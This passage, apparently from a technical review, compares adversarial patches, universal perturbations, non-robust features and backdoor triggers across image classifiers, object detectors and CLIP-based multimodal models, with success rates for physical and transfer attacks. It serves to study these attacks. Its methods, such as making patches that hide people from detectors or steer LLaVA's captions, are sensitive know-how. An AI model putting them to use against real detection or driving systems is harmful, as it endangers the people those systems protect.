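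Lovisotto and colleagues' results for DETR, an object detector that uses attention, are clearer. They computed some patches solely to attract attention in the first attention layer. These patches cut DETR's average precision from 53–57 to 2–30, depending on the version. Capturing attention can therefore be enough to make a network fail.

But both groups computed a separate patch for each image and counted any wrong class as a success. Gu and colleagues note that universal patches rarely succeed when they cover only one square. Larger universal patches do work on transformers. Shao (2023), in *Random Position Adversarial Patch for Vision Transformers*, made patches that trigger a chosen class from any position, both in image files and in physical tests. These patches plausibly also work by capturing attention, but that is an inference from experiments with other kinds of patch.

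In a transformer, large norms are a less reliable sign of a patch, because some tokens have very large norms in ordinary photographs too. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) traced these tokens to a small set of neurons, fewer than ten in the layer it examined, and found them mostly in uniform areas such as plain backgrounds. These tokens also receive a lot of attention. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) describes the same behaviour, and *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing* (2026) offers a partial cause. Limiting how much image tokens attend to the class token reduced the norm of the unusual tokens by 18% in one model, and that of other tokens by less than 4%. Clipping long vectors in a transformer would therefore also alter tokens that the network normally produces, so Yu and colleagues' result does not automatically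 apply to transformers.

*STRAP-ViT* (Chattopadhyay, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that a patch's effect depends on only a few tokens. Chattopadhyay and colleagues looked for tokens with unusual statistics just after the network created them, and scrambled the most unusual ones. They tested this against patches made with several methods, including those of Brown and colleagues and Karmon and colleagues. Scrambling enough tokens to cover half of the patch, sometimes only two, brought accuracy to within two or three percentage points of its normal level. However, they used patches made in advance, and destroying half of a patch would probably disable it whether it worked through attention or through sheer size.

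### Associations that people can name

So far a "feature" has been anything in the image that moves the logits, whether or not a person could describe it. In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021) looked for features with a recognisable meaning. They adjusted the internal values of the image generator BigGAN, which tends to produce coherent shapes and objects, instead of adjusting the pixels of a patch. The rest of the procedure was much like Brown and colleagues', with the patch limited to a sixteenth of each source image.

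When the source images were all bees and the target class was "fly", an ordinary patch had fine, noisy detail and no recognisable subject, while the generator's patch showed coloured circles. If the circles were responsible, rather than some hidden detail in them, a natural object with coloured circles should also work. Casper and colleagues tested this by pasting a photo of a traffic light into a photo of a bee. The network's label changed from "bee" with 55% confidence to "fly" with 97%.

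This is a stricter test than looking at a patch and guessing what it means, because the guess led to a prediction that could have failed. It is still a small test. A person chose the objects to try, up to ten for most pairs of classes. The researchers then pasted the chosen object into 50 images and published the six on which the target class gained most. These examples show that the network has the association, but not how often it leads to errors. Casper and colleagues call the evaluation a proof of concept.

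They also tried randomly chosen photographs of the target class as patches, which gave that class an average confidence of only 0.24%. Random photographs are a weak comparison, though, since Salman and colleagues found that a carefully chosen photograph does better. The ten most effective of 100 patches, printed and placed next to nine household objects each, gave the target class an average confidence of 31%, more than half of what they had achieved on the computer.

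The class of the source images affects which patch results, so the image is not mere noise. When Casper and colleagues used traffic lights as the source images and again chose "fly" as the target, they got different patches from those for bees. A bee already has wings and a dark body, so adding coloured circles may be enough to make the network classify it as a fly, while a traffic light has no insect features. Averaging over bees removes what is peculiar to one photograph but keeps anything that works on bees in general. Only averaging over many classes favours a pattern that doesn't depend on features already in the scene.

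### Patterns found and triggers planted

The network classifies a bee with a traffic light as a fly because of an association it picked up from ordinary training data, which the search discovered afterwards. An attacker who controls the training can instead plant an association, for example by adding a small yellow square to some of the training images and labelling them all "toaster". The resulting network behaves normally unless an image contains the square. Researchers call the planted association a backdoor and the square its trigger.

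A trigger and a fixed pattern found in an honestly trained network can both make the network report a chosen class on almost any image. But the explanations above apply only to the pattern found in an honestly trained network. A trigger does not need dominant features or useful directions of its own, because the network was trained to associate it with the chosen class.

*BackWeak* (Wang and Zhao, 2025) distinguishes triggers from universal perturbations by their effect on a clean network, meaning one trained for the same task without tampering. A genuine trigger should have little effect on that network, while a universal perturbation works on it by exploiting weaknesses it already has. Wang and Zhao call a trigger "weak" if it raises the share of images that a clean network assigns to the target class by no more than a small margin, such as ten percentage points.

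Many published triggers would not meet this standard. Researchers often optimise a trigger so that the network outputs the target class, which is the same calculation that produces a universal perturbation. Wang and Zhao examined several triggers designed to survive distillation, a process in which a small network learns to imitate a large one. They found that many of these triggers also had a strong effect on clean networks, so much of the backdoor's apparent success may come from the pattern itself. They also showed that the planted association can be enough on its own. They very gently fine-tuned a network on a nearly invisible trigger that had a negligible effect on clean networks, and networks that later learned from this one also responded to the trigger.

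A pattern that makes a downloaded network classify every image as a toaster is not by itself evidence that someone tampered with the network. To check, someone would have to try the same pattern on a clean network trained on similar data. If the pattern failed there, that still would not prove tampering, because patterns designed for one clean network often fail on another.

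## How designed patterns compare with imperceptible perturbations

A toaster sticker makes large changes to a few pixels, while an imperceptible perturbation makes tiny changes to nearly all of them. The two can affect a classifier's output about equally, because many tiny changes can add up to as much as a few large ones.

A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 values. On a scale from 0 to 1, a common limit for imperceptible perturbations is 8/255 per value, and changing every value by that much gives a total change of about 4,722. A patch that changes only 5% of the values, by an average of 0.5 each, gives a total of about 3,763. That average is realistic because, if the original values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, pushing each one to whichever end helps the target class moves it by 0.5 on average.

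Suppose the target class's logit trails the leading one by 15, and this gap is a weighted sum of the pixel values, with weights whose absolute values average 0.005. If every change favors the target class, the tiny changes shift the gap by 23.6 and the patch shifts it by 18.8, so either is enough to change the label. The smallest uniform change that closes the gap is 15 divided by the sum of the weights' absolute values, or about 5/255 per pixel value. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives a formula for linear classifiers that changes each value by twice this minimum, which reverses the gap.

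The patch is much easier to see because its changes are about 16 times as large wherever they occur. Goodfellow and colleagues compared the tiny changes to "accidental steganography" (steganography is hiding a message in a picture). A linear classifier responds to the signal that matches its weights even if other signals in the image are much stronger.

The arithmetic gives every pixel an average weight, although a patch does better where the weights are large. It also treats pixels separately, while a real network responds to combinations of them, such as edges and textures. The weights are themselves an approximation that holds only near the original image. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that images and their adversarial versions lie in different linear regions of a network, and that the network is less linear in the adversarial direction than in a random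 one. This contradicts a literal reading of the linear explanation, although many small changes can still add up in a network that is only roughly linear. A patch changes its pixels much more than an imperceptible perturbation does, so the approximation is less reliable for patches.

### The usual differences

The table compares typical patterns with a target class. The maker of each one also needs the network's weights or a substitute for them.

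| | Image-specific perturbation | Universal perturbation | Adversarial patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Hard to see | Hard to see, with a higher risk of visible traces | Obvious |
| Dependence on the image | Works on one image | Works on most images | Works in most scenes |
| Moving the pattern across the image | Usually fails after a few pixels | Often still works | Works at any position used in training |
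| Resemblance to the target class | Looks like noise, even magnified | Shows parts of the class when magnified | Often shows some features of the class |
| What the maker must know about the image | The exact image | What typical images look like | What typical scenes look like, and the likely sizes and angles |

A universal perturbation is more likely to leave visible traces because it cannot adapt to each picture. *Universal Image Immunization against Diffusion-based Image Editing via Semantic Injection* (2026) reports this problem with perturbations that protect pictures from unwanted editing by AI.

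Whether an attack is practical often depends on what its maker must know. *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models* (2025) describes three kinds of attacker who might target a system that classifies images of tissue. One has an exact digital copy of the patient's image, another knows only the type of tissue, and the third knows neither. A perturbation made for one type of tissue cut accuracy from 97% to 1.4% on the images used to compute it, but only to 30% on new images of the same type.

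Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed a universal perturbation for GoogLeNet from only 500 photographs, fewer than one per ImageNet class, and it changed the network's label for more than 30% of new photographs. A perturbation computed from 10,000 photographs changed the label for 79%.

A toaster sticker is both visible and universal, so it differs from an imperceptible, image-specific perturbation in two ways. To isolate the effect of universality, researchers have to compare perturbations of the same size.

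### Changing only universality

In *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, Park, Wei and colleagues (2021) used projected gradient descent to make image-specific and universal perturbations with the same target classes and size limits. Each universal perturbation had to work on many photographs. Most of the tests used a ResNet-18 and ten broad classes built from ImageNet, such as "bird", "truck" and "fungus".

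When magnified, the image-specific perturbations looked like noise, while the universal ones contained recognisable bird and dog heads, outlines of cars, and mushrooms. To check whether these shapes were incidental, the researchers cut 64 random squares out of each universal perturbation and tested each square alone. The squares with the highest attack success rates looked most like the target class, in the researchers' own judgement. The less recognisable areas also mattered a little, because blanking them out or replacing them with copies of the best squares lowered the success rate in perturbations with a limit on each pixel value.

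To test whether perturbations still work when moved, Park and colleagues shifted them over 256 fixed photographs. The success rate of image-specific perturbations fell to 10%, chance level for ten classes, after a shift of more than eight pixels. Universal perturbations became less effective but still worked on many images.

The researchers had not trained the universal perturbations on shifted images, but they offer an argument for why the perturbations still tolerate shifts. A photograph moved ten pixels to the left is still an ordinary photograph, so a universal perturbation should work on it. If the combined picture is then moved ten pixels back to the right, a network that tolerates small shifts will give it the same label. The photograph is now in its original place, and the perturbation is ten pixels to the right of where it was. The shifted perturbation must therefore work on the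 original photograph too. The argument does not apply to image-specific perturbations, because nothing makes them work on the moved photograph.

In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) applied random crops, flips, small rotations and colour changes to images with image-specific perturbations, and the network still classified them as the target class 95% of the time. This doesn't necessarily contradict the shift test, because they moved the photograph and the perturbation together, and the network's training had included the same kinds of change. Evidently, an image-specific perturbation depends more on its alignment with the details of its photograph than on its position in the frame.

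Making a pattern visible does not ensure that it still works when moved, either. Karmon and colleagues' plainly visible patches for a single image could fail after moving by one pixel.

### Features that help a classifier but break easily

The recognisable shapes in universal perturbations might mean that these perturbations contain more information about their class. Park and colleagues tested this with a method from *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019).

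Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image $x$ into a number, such as a measure of how furry it looks. With two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

$$\mathbb{E}[y \cdot f(x)] > 0$$

It is robustly useful if it still does so after the worst permitted perturbation $\delta$ of each image:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min_{\delta}\; y \cdot f(x+\delta)\big] > 0$$

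A non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second.

*Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2022) presents a simple model that shows why a classifier would use such features. In a version with made-up numbers, one strong feature averages +1 for dogs and −1 for cats, and 10,000 weak features each average +0.02 for dogs and −0.02 for cats. Each weak feature is nearly useless alone because it varies so much from image to image, but together they are very informative. The most accurate classifier weights each feature by its average size and labels an image "dog" if the total score is positive. A typical dog scores 1 + 10,000 × 0.02 × 0.02 = 5.

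An attacker who can change every feature by 0.04 can move the weak ones from +0.02 to −0.02. The dog's score is then 0.96 − 4 = −3.04, and the classifier outputs "cat" although the strong feature has hardly changed.

To find out whether real networks use such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which almost every label looks wrong:

1. They took a training photograph, such as a dog, and picked a target class at random, such as "cat".
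2. They added a small perturbation that made a standard network report "cat".
3. They stored the altered photograph, which still looked like a dog, with the label "cat".
4. They did this for the whole training set, trained a new network on the result, and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

The new network named cats correctly far more often than chance, which would not have happened if the perturbations were meaningless glitches of the original network. In a harder version of the experiment, the target class depended on the true class, so that every dog might be labeled "cat". The visible features were then associated with the wrong label during training, but the new network still did better than chance.

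| Training data | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, random target class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, target class set by the true class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The new network could only have learned to recognise real cats from patterns in the perturbations, so those patterns must also occur in real photographs of cats. According to *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), research groups that had doubted this result later replicated and extended it. Crawford and colleagues got 62.0% and 33.4% when they repeated the two CIFAR-10 experiments. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) extends the finding to medical images.

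But not every adversarial example uses these features, as Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge. Crawford and colleagues deliberately made perturbations that fooled one network but not others of the same design. They call these perturbations "adversarial bugs" because they exploit a quirk of one network. Networks trained on images with these perturbations, again with the target classes as labels, scored only 11.3% and 7.8%, about the same as guessing.

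Bugs also turn up in searches that aren't designed to find them, mostly among very small perturbations. With a limit of 3/255, about 40% of the successful perturbations on a standard CIFAR-10 network hardly affected four other networks that differed only in their random starting points. That share fell to 0.2% with a limit of 8/255. Non-robust features are therefore a good explanation for perturbations of the usual size, but a weaker one for the very smallest.

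*Natural Jammers* (2026) describes 2023 work arguing that non-robust features are useful only to networks that learn from labelled examples. That would make these features less fundamental than Ilyas and colleagues suggest, but they could still be useful to ordinary image classifiers, which learn from labels.

### Recognisable patterns that teach a network less

When Park and colleagues ran the random-target experiment with both kinds of perturbation, the universal ones taught the new network much less:

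| Photographs and size limit | Trained on image-specific perturbations | Trained on universal perturbations |
|---|---|---|
| Ten broad ImageNet classes, limit on the overall size | 74.5% | 23.2% |
| Ten broad ImageNet classes, limit of 8/255 per value | 78.7% | 26.5% |
| CIFAR-10, limit on the overall size | 64.3% | 23.3% |

Failed attacks do not explain the gap, because the researchers kept only the images on which the universal perturbation had worked and reduced the image-specific training set to match. The scores are above the 10% expected from guessing, but they are low compared with those of a ResNet-18 that learns from fixed, random features, which gets more than 30%.

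They also computed perturbations that had to serve different numbers of photographs, and trained a new network on each kind:

| Photographs sharing one perturbation | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the new network | 74.5% | 57.1% | 61.3% | 57.4% | 34.3% | 21.8% | 19.1% |

Accuracy fell unevenly, but it had more than halved by 16 photographs, while recognisable shapes became obvious only at about 64. Most of the useful information was therefore lost before the perturbations started to look meaningful, so the shapes cannot simply have replaced it.

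Having to split the size limit between two photographs does not explain why shared perturbations give lower accuracy. When Park and colleagues halved the limit for image-specific perturbations, the new network still scored 76.6%, compared with 57.1% for full-sized perturbations shared by two photographs. The variety of the photographs also explains little, since accuracy rose only to 27.1% when each perturbation had to work on just one narrow class, such as terriers.

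More likely, how much a pattern looks like a bird and how much a new network can learn from it depend on different things. A person needs only one clear bird's head to call a pattern birdlike, but a new network has to learn enough different cues to recognise thousands of real birds, many of them small, turned away or half hidden. If every training image labelled "bird" contains much the same faint head, the network can fit those labels by detecting that head, and training does little to make it learn other cues. Image-specific perturbations can use different weak cues in each photograph. These cues mean nothing to a person, but together they cover much more of what distinguishes birds in real photographs.

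This account is an inference, but it fits what the researchers saw. Universal perturbations for the same class looked alike even when computed separately. Accuracy barely rose when the researchers used more perturbations or added a penalty to make them more varied, and the penalty mostly rearranged the same shapes. Park and colleagues themselves suggest that a shared perturbation may have to interact with different non-robust features in each photograph.

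A perturbation that gives a new network little information can still strongly affect the original one. Zhang and colleagues found from the logits that a universal perturbation can dominate the image in the original network.

The faint shapes also show that a non-robust feature can be recognisable. When Park and colleagues amplified a universal perturbation for "bird", it affected standard networks more but still had no effect on an adversarially trained one. The standard networks were responding to something a person would call a bird's head, but it was too faint for a person to notice in the photograph.

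Park and colleagues did not test patches. Like a universal perturbation, a patch trained on many scenes has to work across many images, so a new network would probably also learn little from it, even if the patch closely resembled the class it triggers.

### Universal but nearly invisible

The universal perturbations of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues are hard to see in most photographs because they change each pixel value by at most 10. Like a sticker, though, a single perturbation works on many photographs. On six networks, these perturbations changed the labels of between 78% and 94% of 50,000 new photographs.

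These perturbations had no target class, yet most of the altered photographs ended up in a few "dominant" classes. The researchers suspect that these classes occupy large regions of the space of possible images, which makes them easy to reach from almost any image. So even without a target, the search may find a pattern that promotes particular classes. A single universal perturbation can also send images with different content to different targets, as *Semantic Router* (2025) demonstrates.

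### A patch that people do not notice

*IAP* (Dutta and Zhang, 2025), by contrast, describes a method for making patches that are hard to see. The method looks for a place where the network is easy to influence and people are unlikely to notice changes, such as a textured area. The patch starts as an exact copy of the photograph underneath. The method then changes the patch to lower the loss on the target class and raise it on the true class, with a penalty for visible changes. It adjusts the brightness of each pixel but keeps its base colour.

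The patches covered 14% of the image and made each of four networks classify more than 99% of ImageNet photographs as "toaster". Dutta and Zhang showed pairs of images, one clean and one altered, to 28 people with a background in machine learning. The participants correctly picked out the altered image only 4.2% of the time, compared with 94.5% for patches made by projected gradient descent.

People noticed the patches that could change each pixel value by at most 16/255, but missed the ones with no such limit. A numerical limit is therefore only a rough guide to visibility. The location of the changes and their effect on colour can matter more than their size.

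Dutta and Zhang computed each invisible patch for a single known photograph, which took about 19 seconds on one of the networks, whereas Brown and colleagues' sticker was designed to work across many scenes. An invisible patch has to match what is underneath it, so one made to blend into a lawn would show up on a kitchen table. A change can be both universal and invisible when it is tiny and spread out, as universal perturbations are, but these properties are harder to combine in a patch.

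### Correct labels for a bad purpose

Helpful patches promote the true class, but a pattern that does this can also be abused. *With False Friends Like These, Who Can Notice Mistakes?* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2020) describes "hypocritical examples", which are images that a network gets wrong until someone adds a small perturbation that makes it answer correctly. If someone hides these perturbations in the images used to approve a system, a bad network can pass. In one scenario, an attacker disguised as a road cleaner alters stop signs along the official test route for self-driving cars.

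They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 90% of the labels wrong. It got 9.8% of ordinary test images right, but 100% when the images were perturbed by at most 8/255 per value. The next table gives their results for a larger network, WideResNet-28-10, with the same limit.

| What the network learned from | Ordinary images | Perturbed away from the true class | Perturbed towards the true class |
|---|---|---|---|
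| Correctly labelled photographs | 95.4% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Photographs with random labels | 10.2% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Random noise instead of photographs | 11.4% | 0.0% | 98.4% |
| Nothing (no training) | 10.1% | 0.3% | 40.6% |

The network trained on random labels cannot distinguish dogs from ships, so its perfect score comes entirely from the perturbations. This is an extreme version of the problem with helpful patches, where a high score may show only that the pattern indicates the correct class. Evaluators should therefore test a network on images that nobody with an interest in the result could have altered.

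Hypocritical perturbations can also do harm in training data. In the 2022 model of dogs and cats, the weak features for dogs average +0.02 in ordinary photographs. Suppose someone moves every feature in the training images by 0.04 towards the correct class, raising that average to +0.06. Adversarial training with a limit of 0.04 then prepares the network for values as low as +0.02, so the weak features still look reliable and the network learns to depend on them. In ordinary photographs, however, an attacker can push them down to −0.02. Tao and colleagues proved in 2022 that, in this model, the training limit has to be at least 0.06 to prevent this. Moving the training features away from the correct class looks more harmful but does no such damage.

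### Correct labels for a good purpose

Bhange, Aïvodji and Creager (2026), in *Test-Time Collective Action*, use small perturbations to help people whom a classifier serves badly. One of their examples is a photo-sharing site whose automatic tags are wrong more often for some users than for others. The users cannot retrain the classifier or see its weights, but they can submit images and read the probabilities it returns.

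Users pool their queries to label a public collection of images, then train five substitute networks to reproduce the answers. They use these networks to compute one small perturbation for each affected class that lowers the average loss on that class. Each user adds the perturbation for the correct class to their own photographs before uploading them. In tests on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a set of faces, modest-sized groups closed most of the gap in accuracy. Users working alone, with a new perturbation for every image, needed up to 308 times as many queries to reach similar accuracy.

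These perturbations are small, reusable within a class and intended to help, but the site's owner could not infer that purpose from the pixels. Adding the "cat" perturbation to a photograph of a dog would be an ordinary targeted attack. It might not work well, because Bhange and colleagues optimised each perturbation only on images that the substitute model already assigned to that class.

### What counts as an adversarial example

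Visibility, universality and intent are separate properties. A pattern can be visible without working on other images, or universal without being visible, and neither property determines whether its maker wants to help or harm. Whether the resulting label is correct is also a poor guide to intent, because hypocritical examples produce correct labels for a harmful purpose.

Whether a toaster sticker is an "adversarial example" depends on the definition. Tao and colleagues require the altered image to stay within a small distance of the original, which excludes an ordinary sticker. *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations* (2026) allows changes that are either imperceptible or harmless to a human observer, and Dutta and Zhang apply the term to images with patches. The broader definition seems more useful, because the important fact in both cases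 is that a person still sees what is in the picture while the classifier gets it wrong. A banana beside a toaster sticker is still obviously a banana, so the scene is an adversarial example under this definition. A toy plane that a classifier recognises only because of a helpful patch is not, because the classifier gets it right.

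## What happens when the model, the camera or the task changes

Most of the success rates so far come from tests on the network that the designer used, often with the pattern pasted into an image file. In practice, the camera and network that process a sign or sticker may be unfamiliar to the designer, and the system may have to do more than name one class per picture.

### Unfamiliar models

A pattern designed on one network can fail almost completely on another, as Zhang and colleagues' universal "sea lion" perturbation did. In *X-Transfer Attacks*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) designed a single perturbation on many models at once, and it worked far better on other models.

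The researchers used CLIP models, which can classify a picture by comparing its representation with those of class descriptions, such as "an image of a toaster", and choosing the most similar. The perturbation could change each pixel value by at most 12/255. For the targeted version, the researchers chose a sentence and maximised its average similarity to the altered photographs. The untargeted version pushed the representation of each altered photograph away from that of the original.

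The program drew on a pool of 16, 32 or 64 image encoders, the parts of CLIP models that process pictures. The pools included convolutional networks and vision transformers. At each step, the program favoured the encoders that the perturbation was fooling least. Huang and colleagues then tested the perturbation on nine encoders outside the pool, using eight sets of photographs.

| Encoders in the pool | Untargeted: accuracy lost, average | Targeted: success, average | Targeted: success on ImageNet |
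|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48.4% | – | – |
| 16 | 69.2% | 75.8% | 50.1% |
| 32 | 73.6% | 79.7% | 56.0% |
| 64 | 75.6% | 80.4% | 57.2% |

"Accuracy lost" is a share of the accuracy on clean photographs. A targeted attack succeeded only if the model ranked the chosen sentence above every class in the dataset. The targeted average includes CIFAR-10, which has only ten classes and where the attack succeeded every time, so ImageNet, with 1,000 classes, is the harder test. A success rate of 57% is still high for models that were not used in the design.

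Training on many models, like training on many scenes, helps because averaging the gradients favours what they have in common. With the pool of 16, using one encoder per step worked about as well as using all 16, and took 0.3 days of processor time instead of 8. Picking encoders at random rather than selecting them carefully only lowered the result from 69.2% to 66.9%, so most of the gain comes from the variety of the pool.

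The gains flatten as the pool grows, and they are not due only to the number of models, because the largest pool also added bigger ones. Some of these were closely related to the test models. For example, the pool included a "plus" version of one test encoder, EVA02-E/14, that was trained on the same data. But OpenAI trained five of the nine test encoders on its own collection of images, which no encoder in the pool had used.

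The type of network also matters. Perturbations made on convolutional encoders transferred poorly to transformers, but those made on transformers could transfer to convolutional encoders. Adversarial training gave much more protection. On two CLIP encoders trained this way, the untargeted perturbations removed only 13% and 7% of the accuracy. Patches from the largest pool removed about 96% on the same two encoders, but Huang and colleagues had relaxed the penalty on patch size as the pool grew, so the patches may simply have been bigger.

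The perturbations also affected four models that answer in sentences: OpenFlamingo, LLaVA, MiniGPT-4 and BLIP2. When the target was a great white shark flying over a bridge, LLaVA described a night view of a city as "A shark is flying over a city." When the target was a threat to destroy someone's belongings, it described a cityscape with luggage and bags. The models often expressed the target's main idea but seldom reproduced the sentence. They averaged between 11 and 18 on a standard measure of overlapping word sequences, where an exact match scores 100. All four use language models with at most 7 billion parameters, small by current standards, so these results provide little evidence about the leading multimodal models of 2026.

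### Hiding an object transfers better than naming a false one

In *Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores*, Na, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained object detectors to recognise snacks and fruit for a shop without staff, then compared patches with three different goals on the same products. A "hiding" patch makes the detector miss a product, a "creating" patch makes it report a chosen product that isn't there, and an "altering" patch makes it report a chosen product instead of the real one.

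The table gives success rates on the detector YOLOv5. For the last column, the researchers designed the patches on another detector, Faster R-CNN. They ran all the tests on image files, except the tests with printed patches.

| Goal | Random noise | Designed on YOLOv5 | Designed on YOLOv5, printed | Designed on Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding, snacks | 34% | 91% | 69% | 50% |
| Creating, snacks | 0.3% | 33% | 24% | 1.3% |
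| Altering, snacks | 0.1% | 18% | 10% | 0.5% |
| Hiding, fruit | 39% | 91% | 78% | 55% |
| Creating, fruit | 0.6% | 48% | 45% | 0.8% |
| Altering, fruit | 0.8% | 21% | 10% | 1.3% |

On the unfamiliar detector, patches designed to trigger a specific false class did barely better than random noise. Patches designed to hide products still worked about half the time, though random noise hid more than a third of the products. There are far more ways to make a detector miss an object than to make it report one particular product.

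Na and colleagues also trained a substitute detector to imitate YOLOv5's outputs. Patches designed on the substitute did better, at 11% to 21% for creating and 5% to 10% for altering. The substitute was a larger version of YOLOv5, so the similar architecture may explain part of the improvement.

A larger comparison also found that hiding transfers well. In *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) designed patches on each of eight detectors and tested them on all eight. They counted an image as a success if at least one person in it had no detection box touching them. This is stricter for each person than the usual standard, under which a patch can seem to work because it has split one good box into several partial ones.

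A patch's success often depended more on how easy the target detector was to fool than on whether the patch was designed for it. On YOLOv3-tiny, a small and fast detector, the patches succeeded in 54% to 86% of images, depending on which detector they were designed on. On YOLOv4, they succeeded in 26% to 44%, and the patch designed on YOLOv4 itself did worst.

### Printing, light, distance and angle

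Printing changes a pattern's colours and lighting changes its brightness before it reaches the classifier. The camera's distance and angle determine how many pixels the pattern covers. A sticker that is 80 pixels wide at two metres is about 18 pixels wide at nine. Seen from 60 degrees to one side, it looks half as wide as it does from the front.

When a camera captures a pattern with fewer pixels, neighbouring colours blend. Suppose a pattern has stripes one pixel wide, with brightness alternating between 0.9 and 0.1. Halving the image size averages each light stripe with a dark one, leaving a uniform 0.5. Stripes four pixels wide would shrink to two pixels but remain visible. Optimisation often produces fine detail, which the camera removes first.

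For *APRICOT*, Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2019) collected more than 1,000 photographs of printed patches in public places, at varied distances and angles and in varied light. The patches targeted several classes on three object detectors. The researchers concluded that it is very hard to keep a patch effective in uncontrolled surroundings. Some patches still made a detector report the target class, occasionally even a detector they were not made for.

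Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, designed patches to survive rescaling. Their patches hide people from detectors, but the blending of pixels during rescaling affects any pattern with fine detail. At every training step, their program groups similar neighbouring pixels, gives each group its average colour, and averages the gradient over each group. If half of a group's pixels should get lighter and the other half darker by the same amount, the changes cancel, so detail finer than a group cannot build up. The groups can change shape during training.

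On image files, the standard measure of how well YOLOv2 finds people fell from 100 to 25 with an older patch, and to 22 and 16 with two of the new ones. Grouping the pixels only after training gave 31, making the patch less effective than with no grouping. Training evidently has to account for the coarser structure from the start.

For the physical tests, Bagley and colleagues displayed the patches on a screen attached to life-size cardboard cut-outs of celebrities. This let them change the patch while keeping the pose, position and lighting the same. They filmed from two to nine metres away and from up to 45 degrees to either side. The new patches beat the older one at most distances and angles. All the patches tended to weaken with distance, but erratically, with sudden jumps. Even without a patch, the detector's confidence in the cut-outs fell with distance, so a simple count of missed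 people would have made the patches look more effective at long range than they were.

The results were weaker on real people, where the patches failed in most of the tests with changed positions and rotations. On image files, the patches had some effect on seven other detectors. Physical tests on other detectors combined the changes of model and camera, each of which weakens a pattern, and Bagley and colleagues considered those results too poor to report.

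A camera with higher resolution does not necessarily help a patch either. Cao and colleagues point out that designers usually train patches on images about 600 pixels wide, in which people are fairly large. Images from driving cameras are 1,200 to 1,920 pixels wide, and pedestrians fill a much smaller part of them. They therefore added wide borders to half of their training images, which made the people relatively smaller without removing detail. Together with a new loss function, this raised the average success rate of patches designed on YOLOv2 from 36% to 48% across seven sets of driving images.

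*AngleRoCL* (Ji, Fu and colleagues, 2025) studied how viewing angle affects patches that make a detector report a stop sign. The researchers used an image generator to make 50 patches from each of 15 descriptions, such as "a blue square stop sign", and tested them from 180 simulated angles. For most descriptions, the detector's confidence was highest from the front and fell towards the sides. Adding a request that the sign be detectable from all directions made the patches less effective.

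Ji and colleagues then optimised a new "word" for the generator, using YOLOv5's confidence at many simulated angles as feedback. The new word made the patches 59% more effective on image files and 82% more effective in physical tests. These gains are relative, so a rise from 20% to about 36% would count as an 82% gain.

In Na and colleagues' shop, hiding and altering worked less well on average when the patterns were printed, while creating fruit worked about as well as before. Results varied widely between target classes, some of which never worked when printed. The printed tests used only a few products and target classes, so that selection may explain some of the difference from the tests on image files.

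### Size and placement

A patch's success also depends on where it is placed in the image. Kimhi and colleagues took ready-made patches for ten target classes and pasted them into ImageNet photographs in three sizes, at positions two pixels apart. They ran more than 100 million tests on a ResNet-50. For two of the patches, the table shows how often the network's label changed at the most damaging position in each photograph.

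| Patch width | Share of image | "Plate" patch | "Guitar" patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 pixels | 5% | 84% | 94% |
| 25 pixels | 1.25% | 79% | 82% |
| 10 pixels | 0.2% | 69% | 71% |

These results are the best cases from thousands of positions tried on each photograph. At a random position, the "plate" patch changed the label 39% of the time when it was 50 pixels wide and 19% when it was 25. Any wrong label counted as a success, so the results don't show how often the network reported "plate". A tiny patch may succeed by covering a detail such as an animal's eye. Testing a plain grey square in the same places would show how often that happens.

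An attacker usually can't try thousands of positions, so Kimhi and colleagues also tested a shortcut. They used a separate program to mark the pixels that probably belonged to an object, then put the patch where it covered the most marked pixels. For the larger "plate" patch, this raised the success rate by six or seven percentage points over random placement on four ordinary networks, and by three on an adversarially trained one. The most damaging positions were mostly on the object, but much of the object was not especially sensitive.

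In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues (2025) counted how often the network reported the target class. They mapped how much each part of the image influenced that class's score and placed patches at the most influential point. On ResNet-50, a patch covering 2% of the image succeeded 94% of the time at that point, 2% of the time at random positions and never in the centre. In another test, patches 8, 16 and 32 pixels wide succeeded 5%, 68% and 94% of the time, respectively.

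Training always placed the patch at the highlighted point, so its failure elsewhere may be due more to that training than to which parts of an image are weak. The figures for random placement are also uncertain, because the paper gives both 58% and 98% for what appears to be the same test on a vision transformer. Kazoom and colleagues call their method black-box, but its training used the tested network's own probability for the target class, so their success rates, many of them above 99%, are not evidence of transfer.

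### From one label to many objects

Brown and colleagues predicted that a system that labels each object separately would report their patch as a toaster and still name everything else correctly. This is reasonable to expect because a detector classifies each region separately, whereas a classifier gives one label to the whole scene. With a detector, the patch on one side of the table need not affect the label of the banana on the other.

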